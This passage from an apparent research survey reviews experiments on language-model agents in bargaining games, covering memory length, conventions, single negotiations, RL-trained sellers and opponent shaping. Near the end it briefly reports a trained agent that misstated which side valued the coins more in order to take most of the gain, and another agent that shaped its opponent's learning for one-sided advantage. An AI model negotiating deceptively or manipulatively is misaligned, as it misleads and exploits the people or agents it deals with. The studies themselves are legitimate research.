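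Rawat warns that deep learners can also settle on a poor strategy without any visible sign. A network may undervalue a demand it rarely makes, yet still make accurate predictions for the demands it usually makes. Low prediction error during training is therefore no evidence that the network has found the best bargain available to it.

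## Language model agents that bargain with a record of past rounds

When a deep Q-learner loses a deal, training adjusts its network slightly, and the effect lasts. A language model agent usually works differently. A *large language model* is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns a text into a reply, normally stay fixed once it is in use. To make it bargain repeatedly, a programmer runs it in a loop:

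1. The program writes a *prompt* containing the rules of the game, the agent's role and a record of past rounds.
2. The model replies with a move, often after some written reasoning.
3. The program plays the move and adds the result to the record.
4. For the next round, it sends the longer record to the same unchanged model.

Everything the agent has learned from its deals is therefore in the text of the prompt. A programmer can erase that learning by deleting the record, or paste in another agent's record and have the agent behave as though it had made those deals itself.

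The contents of the record determine which sampling rule the agent could follow. If the record lists only the agent's own payoffs, the agent has no more information than a payoff sampler. Knowing the rules of the game and the opponents' past demands is enough for action sampling. The sample can be no larger than the record, but the model may use only part of the record and may give some rounds much more weight than others.

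### Expectations from training

A language model has already learned from human writing how people tend to bargain, whereas agents in the sampling models know nothing about their opponents before they take a sample. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language model agents with the profiles of survey respondents played a single round of the ultimatum game. They offered 41 out of 100 on average, and responders were much more likely to refuse low offers. These agents had no past deals, so their offers and refusals can't have come from small samples of experience.

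This may be partly because the game is well known. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that the training text probably includes decades of published results on the standard games. A model that offers 41 may be reproducing published results from human players.

Models also copy behaviour that the prompt describes. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one of them. The models then favoured that currency in their own choices, although less often when doing so cost them more. They showed the same bias when the reported choices revealed no preference, such as people taking 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other.

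If a seller's record in a demand game shows buyers demanding 8, the seller should ask for 2. Copying the buyers and asking for 8 would lose the deal.

### How much of the record an agent uses

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person or agent chose between the same two options 100 times. They did not know the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid. Some agents received the earlier rounds as an ongoing chat, while others received a full list of past results in every prompt.

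There were four tasks. In one, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky option paid 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise lost 10. In another, the risky option lost 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise paid 10. An agent who draws a sample of k past rounds, with k no more than ten, and picks whichever option paid more in them takes the first gamble only if the sample contains no large loss. The probability of that is 0.9 to the power k. She takes the second gamble only if the sample contains a large gain. These predictions can be set beside the results:

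| | Chose the gamble with a rare loss | Chose the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a sample of 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Predicted for a sample of 2 | 81% | 19% |
| Predicted for a sample of 3 | 73% | 27% |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |

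In both tasks, people's averages fit a sample of three almost exactly, but people were not simply using the last three rounds. Their reaction to a rare result was weakest three rounds later and then grew stronger again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns in the sequence.

The models' averages do not fit any single sample size, but most of their individual choices matched the option that had paid more in the previous round. Horowitz and Plonsky found this match in 78–91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the format, and in 67% of people's. A rule based on the average of all past rounds matched only 51–67% of the models' choices. In one task both options paid nothing half the time, so the previous round often gave no guidance. Without that task, the previous-round rule matched 82–97% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

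The full list made little difference, although the models could have calculated the averages from it. Agents that received it still followed the last outcome in 82–84% of their choices. Two rounds after a rare result, the models behaved almost as though it had never happened. The main exception was Gemini, which improved steadily in two of the four tasks when it had the full list.

For GPT-4o mini in the chat format, the better-fitting rule was instead to keep the current option after a gain and otherwise switch. This rule also uses only the last round. These agents therefore had an effective sample size close to 1, even with up to 99 rounds in the prompt. If they bargained in the same way, one opponent's behaviour could reverse their demands, and a market of buyers and sellers might have no stable convention, as in the demand game with a sample of one.

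### Newer models and early choices

Later experiments found almost the opposite pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 repeated choices between two options, X and Y, that paid out at random. When the options were equally good and the models ran with little randomness, they switched after only 3–9% of losses, far less often than an agent that followed the last outcome would have. They almost always chose X first and then mostly kept to it.

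The age of the models may not be the only reason for this difference. Horowitz and Plonsky's agents saw what the other option would have paid, while agents in a standard bandit task see only the result of the option they chose. Switching also depends on how random the model's settings are. When X paid out 75% of the time and Y 25%, Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% of losses with little randomness and after 51% with the most random settings.

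Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models favour recent results because the latest sentences in ordinary conversation are usually the best guide to the next word. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the newer models also produce text one word at a time but were hardly affected by their latest loss.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 also found too little exploration:

- In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to hand each of 50 tasks to one of two partners, one of whom was better. Over 30 runs, every model tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and to stay with it. In many runs, this was the worse partner.
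- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but their proposals stayed close to ones they had already tried. A tool that estimated uncertainty brought their choices closer to their stated intentions.
- *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared agents with people in unfamiliar environments. People tried more varied strategies from one attempt to the next, while agents more often reused whatever had worked.

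None of these tasks involved bargaining. If bargaining agents behave the same way, their effective sample is the first few deals, and a longer record adds little because it mostly shows the results of a single choice. A proposer whose first offer of 45% is accepted would keep offering 45% and never find out whether 25% would have been enough. Its offers would look fair and stable, but they would reflect its training and lack of experimentation, and it would have learned very little from responders.

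This behaviour resembles that of the Q-learner that stopped making the low offer after one refusal. Payoff sampling is a poor model of an agent that behaves this way, at any sample size, because payoff samplers keep retesting every option.

The length of the record can still matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied it from 0 to 80 rounds in games where agents could cooperate or defect. One group of models often defected without a record. Their cooperation peaked when they saw five rounds or fewer, usually two, and then fell as the record grew. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was willing to end a cycle of retaliation when it saw only the last two rounds, but when it saw 80, it concluded that its opponent was persistently uncooperative. Two bargainers who each insist on their own terms could get stuck in the same way, because a long record of failed deals could convince each that the other will never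 give way.

### Conventions among agents with short memories

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such agents learn from one another. They used the *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. In the main experiments, the agents were 24 copies of one model, and the names were ten letters. Each agent's prompt showed both players' choices and its own score from its last five meetings, with no mention that it belonged to a population.

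The populations nevertheless agreed on a single name. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 populations took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

In a version with only two names, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to each possible memory. After a successful first meeting, an agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time. After a failed one, it switched to the name its partner had chosen 97.3% of the time.

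With no memory, these agents chose Q and M about equally often, but by the third meeting they chose M 56% of the time because they treated mirror-image memories differently. Agents that had first played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the names reversed, they chose Q in only 45%. More agents then met partners who used M, so M succeeded more often, and the population usually settled on it.

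A developer who tested only agents without a record would have found no bias towards either name. In a bargaining market, a similar difference in how a model uses buyers' and sellers' records could determine which side gets the larger share.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents.

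*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places agents on networks, where they meet only their neighbours, and varies how many past meetings they remember. It uses the same payoffs. When an agent's memory is full, each new meeting replaces the oldest, as in Young's model of bargaining.

A naming game has no sum to divide. Both players earn the same from a match whichever name they choose, so there is no stronger or weaker side and no unequal convention. The game also cannot reveal which learning rule the agents follow. With two names, an agent that makes the best reply to its last partner, one that copies its last partner, and one that changes its choice only after a failure all do exactly the same thing. In the demand game with demands of 2, 5 and 8, they behave differently:

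| Last round (own demand, partner's demand) | Best reply to the partner | Copying the partner | Changing only after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8 (no deal) | 2 | 8 | 2 or 8 |
| 2, 2 (deal) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 5 (deal) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5, 5 (deal) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rules also lead to different long-run outcomes. Suppose everyone in a single population changes demands only after a failure. Once nobody demands 8, every deal closes and nobody changes again. Some agents may then ask for 2 indefinitely, so some divisions are unequal, and when two of these agents meet, they leave 6 of the 10 unclaimed.

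Unequal payoffs would turn the naming game into a bargaining game. If a match on Q paid 80 to one side and 20 to the other, and a match on M paid the reverse, it would be a contract game with two unequal conventions. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs in future work.

### Negotiating a single deal

Most experiments on language model negotiators study a single negotiation. The prompt contains the offers made so far, but nothing from earlier negotiations. These experiments show how agents respond to an opponent within a deal, and what split they reach when they haven't learned from other deals.

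Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three players trade coloured chips. Each player knew how much the chips were worth to them but not to the others, and each made three proposals in turn. They recruited 216 people, then replayed the same games with groups of language model agents. They also tested Bayesian agents, programs that start with the true range of possible valuations and rule out any that conflict with the trades others accept or refuse.

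In the version with three chip colours, people obtained 59% of the largest possible joint gain, and GPT-4o agents 62%. The Bayesian agents did best in every version, with 74–80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 42–45%.

People and GPT-4o earned similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. The language models often gave away more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused. Each person played two games, and Qian and colleagues found little learning from the first to the second.

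An agent may also understand its opponent without gaining from that understanding. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

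Agents with this list correctly identified the other side's priorities but didn't reliably get better results for themselves. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the best possible contract, buyers scored 0.65 and sellers 0.45 when neither side had the list. When only the seller had it, the buyer's score rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. Failed negotiations also rose from 13% to 22%. The sellers mostly used the information to give buyers what they wanted and rarely asked for anything in return.

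Final prices depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price. In a later test, each agent had to state what it would give up and what it wanted in exchange before making an offer. This requirement didn't make the agreements more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

The largest of these studies is by Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, who ran 9,840 negotiations between language model agents. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller who did not. They took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, for up to ten rounds, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the equilibrium for perfectly rational players. In the main experiment, where each model negotiated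 with a copy of itself, the results were as follows:

| | Negotiations that end in a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible gain captured | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Least capable models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

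Very few of these negotiations failed, whereas the sampling models often predict breakdown in 15% of meetings or more. The rules of the game probably explain much of this difference. In these negotiations, agents who make incompatible proposals can try again for up to ten rounds, but in the demand game one incompatible pair of demands ends the bargaining. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would do in a demand game.

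Liang and Xu's agents lost value through delay. Each prompt included a discount factor that made later agreements worth less, and after discounting, the agents captured only 66% of the possible gain. Because a round between two programs takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat this figure as a test of what would happen if delay reduced the value of a deal, not as an estimate of actual losses.

The division of the gain varied with the model's developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The average over all nine models was 53.5%, close to an equal split despite these differences. The discount factors in the prompts had a larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's factors could explain.

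A more capable model did not always get a larger share. In *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, stronger agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. Liang and Xu found a similar advantage for the stronger of two OpenAI models. But when the leading models from different companies negotiated with one another, Alibaba's highly capable model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller.

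Each of these negotiations started afresh, so the unequal divisions come from the models' training and the instructions in the prompt, not from conventions the agents learned in earlier deals. If such agents later kept records, those divisions would be the starting state for any convention that developed. In the demand game, the starting state can determine whether a market ends in an equal or an unequal split.

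In the Earth-scale simulation, 300 pairs of agents played the ultimatum game for ten rounds each and adjusted their behaviour as they went. The simulation's developers report a pattern consistent with repeated games between people. But because the pairs stayed together, the experiment cannot distinguish refusals meant to get better offers later from mistakes caused by a small sample.

### Thirty past demands

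Zhang and Sarkar came closer to testing action sampling by giving agents an opponent's past demands and asking for a single reply. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, all more recent than the models in most of the studies above.

One of their games was a modified demand game with a prize of 20. If the two demands are compatible, each player receives their demand in full, as usual. If the demands clash, the player who asked for less still gets 80% of their demand, and the other gets nothing. A player facing a greedy opponent therefore does best by asking for slightly less than the opponent does. The best reply to a demand of 20 is 19, which earns 15.2, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

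Zhang and Sarkar used this sequence to measure *depth of reasoning*. A level 0 player demands 20 without thinking about the opponent. Each higher level replies to the one below it, so level 1 demands 19 and level 2 demands 18. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the models gave the correct reply in 49–88% of trials. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, mostly because it stopped one level too early.

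In another condition, the models could instead look up 30 of the opponent's earlier demands. Their scores fell below 3%. Much of the fall is due to the scoring, which counts the reply to the opponent's intended demand as correct, although this is usually not the best reply to the demands in the record. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that the models could not learn from a record.

A level 1 opponent, for example, is meant to demand 19, but the researchers added random variation, so even in the least noisy version only about 12 of its 30 demands are 19. About seven are 18, four are 17 and seven are lower. The scoring treats 18 as the correct reply. But 18 earns 14.4 only when the opponent demands 19 or more and almost nothing otherwise, so it averages 5.9. A demand of 15 undercuts 88% of the opponent's demands and averages 10.5, the highest possible.

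Repeating the calculation for other levels gives similar results, although the gap is small for the deepest level. An agent that made the best reply to the whole record would therefore also have scored close to zero. We cannot tell from the low scores whether the models ignored the record, misread it or used it well. To find out, researchers would need to compare each reply with the best reply to the 30 demands the model saw.

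The models also could not learn from the results, because each made only one decision and was not shown what it had earned. The experiment could measure how agents use a sample, but not whether a population of them would settle on a convention.

### Training that changes the weights

Developers can also make a lasting change to a negotiator by training it on the results of its deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3-30B, to sell products to three buyers with different secret budgets. The seller had a limited number of messages, so it had to decide which buyers to pursue. After each negotiation, it received a reward based on the price:

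(sale price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1.

It received 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it broke the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost.

The seller's behaviour changed in three phases over 72 updates of its weights:

| Updates | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | Negotiations that ended because of a below-cost price fell from about 25% to 0.5% |
| 12–30 | Completed deals rose from about 46% to 62%, at prices still close to cost |
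| 30–72 | The seller's share of the gap between cost and list price rose to about 68%, from about 7% early in training |

In the last phase, the seller learned to start at the list price and test several buyers before focusing on one. By the end, about 97% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget. It had overcome a problem that Liu and colleagues found in untrained models, which explored too little and tended to stay with the highest early bidder.

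The trained seller improved because many past rewards changed its weights, not because it read a record of earlier sales. It begins each negotiation with no memory of previous ones. Its learning therefore resembles that of the deep Q-learner more than that of an agent with a sample of deals in its prompt.

The reward counted only the seller's profit, so training did not encourage the seller to leave buyers a larger share. The final average reward was about 0.55, while completed deals earned about 0.68, so roughly a fifth of negotiations must still have ended without a deal. The buyers' weights stayed fixed throughout, and the result might have been different if the buyers had been learning too.

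According to Liu and colleagues, two earlier papers from 2026, one by Bergemann and co-authors and one by a team led by Liu, found that reinforcement learning also improves negotiators with only one buyer and one seller. The buyers in the newer experiment came from the earlier work by Liu's team and had already learned to protect their own gains.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how many past deals agents see in a game where two sides divide a sum. *The Memory Curse* varies the length of the record, but its agents choose between cooperation and defection. The agents in the naming-game experiments have limited memories but do not divide anything, and those in the negotiation studies bargain without a record of earlier deals.

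A suitable experiment could use the 2-5-8 demand game with separate groups of buyers and sellers and a new partner in every round. At the start, most of the deals in the records would give buyers 8 and sellers 2, with a few demands of 5 on each side. Researchers would change only the number of past deals in the prompt. The way agents use their records then leads to different predictions:

| How agents use the record | One past deal | Two past deals | Three or more |
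|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the whole record | Stays close to the starting mix | Equal split | Buyers get 8, sellers 2 |
| Best reply to the latest deal only | Stays close to the starting mix | Stays close to the starting mix | Stays close to the starting mix |
| Keep any demand that succeeds | Mostly 8 and 2 | Mostly 8 and 2 | Mostly 8 and 2 |
| Ask for half whatever the record shows | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |

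Researchers would also need to run the game with empty records, to see what the agents demand without experience. An equal split is evidence of learning only if the agents would not have chosen it anyway. Giving the game and the demands unfamiliar names would make it harder for a model to rely on descriptions of bargaining experiments in its training data. For each record length, researchers should report separately whether demands settle, how the sides divide the sum and how many deals fail.

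A simpler version of the experiment would need only one agent at a time. If the record shows three opponents' demands, each of them 2, 5 or 8, there are 27 possible records, counting different orders separately. Researchers could present each record many times and measure how often the agent replies with 2, 5 or 8. Comparing records with the same demands in different orders would show whether the agent gives more weight to the first demand or the last. Researchers could then replace the best reply in the sampling equations with the measured replies to predict where a market of such agents would settle.

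## Opponents that adapt or run the same model

The sampling models all assume that each trial or observation involves a new opponent, whose choice is independent of everyone else's, and that nobody bargains to influence what others learn. A prediction built from measured replies would still depend on these assumptions, which are reasonable in a large market of strangers. They fail when the same two parties keep meeting, when bargainers anticipate or steer each other's learning, and when many agents are copies of one language model.

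### Testing a demand on the same partner

Suppose that a buyer and a seller play the demand game with demands of 2, 5 and 8 in every round, and have so far split the sum equally. The seller always makes the best reply to the buyer's last demand. The buyer now tests a demand of 8 three times:

| Test | Buyer's previous demand | Seller's demand now | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
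| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The buyer earns 16 in total, compared with 15 from demanding 5 three times, so she adopts 8 as her demand. But her first test changed the seller's behaviour, so the total measures how readily this seller gives way, not what a demand of 8 earns in the market. She would have earned nothing if this seller had kept demanding 5, or if she had tested 8 on three new sellers who each demanded 5.

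Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, worked out which ways of reacting protect an equal split between regular partners. In their version of the ultimatum minigame, the proposer offers either half (high) or a small share, l (low), and the responder demands half or l at the same time. Players may always go high, always go low, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite of it. Those who copy start high. Another round follows with probability δ, so a relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

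If responders copy, a proposer who always offers l loses the first deal and then gets 1 − l in every later one, because the responder has copied the low offer. Offering half earns 1/2 in every round. Averaged over the relationship, the low offer pays less only if

δ(1 − l) < 1/2.

With l at 0.05, δ has to be below 0.53, which means a relationship of about two rounds. In longer relationships, a proposer who always goes low loses one deal but gains much more from the low offers accepted afterwards. Responders who always demand half protect better, because such a proposer never closes a deal with them. Mandal and his co-authors show that these responders, together with proposers who copy, can resist players who always go low, however long the relationship lasts.

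This pair is still vulnerable to responders who copy. Copiers earn the same as stubborn responders while every offer is high, and more once a few low offers appear. If copiers become common, proposers do better with low offers in long relationships. A convention of low offers is also stable, so repetition makes an equal split possible but doesn't guarantee it. In simulations with 50 players on each side, equal splits were more common when relationships averaged 1.4 rounds than when they averaged ten. By contrast, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is usually more common in longer relationships.

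These players choose simultaneously, whereas a responder in the ordinary ultimatum game sees the offer first, but the main point does not depend on this difference. When the same two players bargain repeatedly, the division moves towards the demand of whichever player refuses to adjust. It is equal if that player insists on half and unequal if she insists on more, and some deals fail before the other player gives way.

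### Replying to the expected reply

A player can also adjust before her opponent does. Sáez-Martí and Weibull added "clever" agents to Young's model of bargaining from a shared record. Khan and Peeters (2012) explain in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* that a clever seller samples past demands by sellers, works out what a buyer would demand in reply to that sample, and makes the best reply to that expected demand. She needs to know the buyers' payoffs to do this.

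Clever agents matter when the two sides have samples of different sizes. Take the earlier market in which buyers observe 1,000 demands and sellers 500. At the equal split, ordinary buyers give way after 20 mistaken demands and ordinary sellers after 10, so the lasting division favours buyers. Now make a few sellers clever:

1. Ten sellers demand 5.1 by mistake.
2. A clever seller's sample of 500 happens to include all ten. She concludes that a buyer who saw this sample would settle for 4.9, so she demands 5.1.
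3. Other clever sellers do the same, until the record contains 20 demands of 5.1.
4. Buyers' samples of 1,000 can now include all 20, and buyers start to settle for 4.9.

The clever seller's forecast was wrong, because an actual buyer has a larger sample and would not yet have given way, but the seller made it come true by acting on it. Ten mistakes are now enough to move either side away from the equal split, so neither has an advantage and the equal split becomes the lasting division.

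Clever buyers would change nothing, because they would expect sellers to hold out until 20 mistakes, but ordinary sellers already give way after 10. Khan and Peeters prove that reasoning more steps ahead brings no further benefit, and that the standard Nash solution also results when both sides include clever agents. In this setting, anticipation pushes towards equality, although the market may take as long to reach it as in Young's original model.

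In a single pair of bargainers, anticipation can instead prevent agreement. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who want to make the same choice but currently make different ones. Each expects the other to switch, so neither does. The same happens in the 2-5-8 game, where a clever buyer always repeats her last demand. If she last demanded 8, she expects the seller to reply with 2, and the best reply to 2 is 8. If she last demanded 2, she expects 8 and demands 2 again.

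Two clever players who both start at 8 therefore never reach a deal. If only one of them is clever, the other gives way and the clever player gets 8. A population that includes some ordinary agents can escape such deadlocks. According to *Clever agents in adaptive learning* (Matros, 2000), clever agents do not change which set of outcomes a population selects in the long run, as long as the population also includes ordinary agents.

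### Teaching the other side

Clever agents forecast what others will do but do not try to change it. Some students in Lyu, Li and Xu's coordination experiment did try, by deviating on purpose. Arigapudi and colleagues note that this kind of teaching was most common in the early rounds and often succeeded, but they expect it to weaken in larger groups.

The small size of the groups helps explain the success. Each student had 13 others to observe, so one teacher appeared in 54% of the others' samples when they saw seven actions, and in 15% when they saw two. In a market of 1,000, a teacher would appear in only 0.7% of samples of seven. She would bear all the losses from teaching, while most of the benefit would go to others on her side.

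An agent that teaches a regular partner to accept different terms keeps the benefit. Suppose a buyer has been getting 8 and a seller 2, and the seller starts to insist on 5. Compared with giving in, the seller loses 2 and the buyer loses 5 each time a deal fails. Whoever wins gets 3 more in every later deal, so the seller makes up for a failure in one deal and the buyer in two. If both care equally about the future, the seller can hold out longer before the losses outweigh the gain, which favours an equal split. But the buyer can also insist on 8, and the longer both hold out, the more deals fail. Lyu, Li and Xu's results do not show how such a contest ends, because everyone in their game preferred the same convention.

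### Programs that shape other learners

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its opponent as part of a fixed environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that drops this assumption. A LOLA learner predicts the opponent's next learning step and adjusts its own behaviour to earn the most after that step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners tend to end up always defecting, while LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

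LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA learner expects to shape others without having to adapt when they shape it. Two clever bargainers make a similar mistake when both hold out for 8, each expecting the other to give in.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. An action's *advantage* is how much more it earns than the agent's average in that situation. Their method adds a term to the usual learning update, proportional to

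(the learner's own recent advantages) × (the opponent's current advantage).

This term makes the learner more likely to repeat moves that help the opponent when recent rounds have gone well for the learner, and less likely when they have gone badly. The learner therefore comes to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used this method to train a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on two negotiation tasks. In one, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and neither knows at first which player values them more. They exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

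Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents, and training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperative ones. The average payoffs per round were:

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
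| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two greedy agents both claim all ten coins and split them equally, so half the coins go to the player who values them less. Five coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more always took all ten, each player would average 50 over many rounds.

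The proportional rule also means that no deal can fail. In the demand game, two claims for all ten coins would leave both players with nothing. These results show that ordinary training makes agents claim too much, but not how often they would lose deals if incompatible claims ended the bargaining.

Two of the new method's eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. But the trained agents were hard to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against one of them, it learned to cooperate. Trained instead against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to take most of the gain, sometimes by misstating which agent valued the coins more.

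A learner that shapes others can also use this ability for one-sided gain, which pushes towards unequal divisions. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model agent learned to influence another that was learning in the ordinary way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It also earned more than its opponent in the game of chicken (also called hawk–dove).

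When both sides can shape each other, the outcome is less clear. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents against a wide variety of partners. The agents learned to adapt within a single episode, which left them open to extortion. Because both sides were open to it, each put pressure on the other, and they ended up cooperating. Cooperation raises the joint gain, but the players could still divide it in many ways.

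### Copies of one model

Independence fails most completely when bargainers run the same model. Suppose two copies have the same prompt and the same record, and their output involves no randomness. They then make the same demand, d. The deal closes only if

2d ≤ the sum,

so only demands of up to half succeed. In the 2-5-8 game, two copies can split the sum equally, get 2 each and leave 6 unclaimed, or both demand 8 and fail. They cannot reach an unequal deal. After the round, both records show the same demands and the same payoffs, so the copies also choose alike in the next round, and in every later one.

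Copies can therefore settle into an unequal convention only if they differ in role, instructions or record, much as Axtell and colleagues' agents needed labels. The argument applies most directly to agents without separate roles, such as two assistants dividing a shared budget. If they reason identically, they can't reach an unequal deal, but they may still fail to reach any deal.

Copies on the same side of a market also make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, each buyer sees three sellers in a market where 70% of sellers demand 5, and independent samples mislead 21.6% of buyers. If the buyers are copies that all read the same three sales, there is a 21.6% chance that every revising buyer concedes together and a 78.4% chance that none does. The average share of revising buyers who concede is the same, but the errors no longer cancel out across the population, so the equations for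 average motion no longer describe the market well. A whole side can jump from one convention towards another after a single misleading sample. Whether such jumps make outcomes more or less equal depends on where the market starts.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which weakens the argument about identical copies. Suppose that two copies play the hawk–dove game and each does the opposite of the other's last move. If both insist in one round, both give way in the next and then both insist again, so half of their deals fail and half are equal splits. Now suppose that each copy occasionally breaks this rule at random. Eventually only one of them does so in a given round, and their moves differ. The copy that insisted then keeps insisting, and the other keeps giving way, until another deviation makes their moves match again. In the long run, 25% of deals fail, 25%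 are equal and 50% are unequal, however rare the deviations are. Both copies earn the same on average, because each gets the larger share equally often.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, similarly assumes that a language model agent draws one plausible belief about its opponent at random and replies to that belief. Two copies with the same record may therefore act on different beliefs. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, these agents still learn to make almost the best replies as a repeated game goes on. The proof doesn't establish whether their bargains will be fair, because both equal and unequal divisions can be equilibria.

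### What copies do in repeated games

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play each other in separate sessions. In one game, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns

its quantity × (its valuation − total quantity).

When both valuations are 15, the Nash equilibrium is for each firm to produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. The firms were run by two copies of the same model, and both started at 5. In the second round, one cut its quantity to 4 while the other stayed at 5, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. Random output or their labels as agent 1 and agent 2 were enough to make their choices differ.

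The agents did not know each other's valuations, and in their written reasoning each assumed that the other's was the same as its own. When the valuations differed slightly, the agents continued to behave alike, even though one could have earned more by behaving differently. When the gap was large, they abandoned restraint and made selfish best replies. The change between the two patterns was sudden.

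The cooperation Yao and colleagues observed came partly from their instructions to the agents. In a companion game about bidding for a resource, they told agents that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to punish an opponent who took advantage. Agents told to maximise only their current payoff moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents that had cooperated stopped cooperating as the last round approached.

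*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found that instructions affected whether strategies written by the same model cooperated. Two models from 2024 wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the standard prompt, strategies that GPT-4o wrote under a cooperative instruction cooperated with each other in practically every round, while those it wrote under an aggressive instruction did so only 30% of the time.

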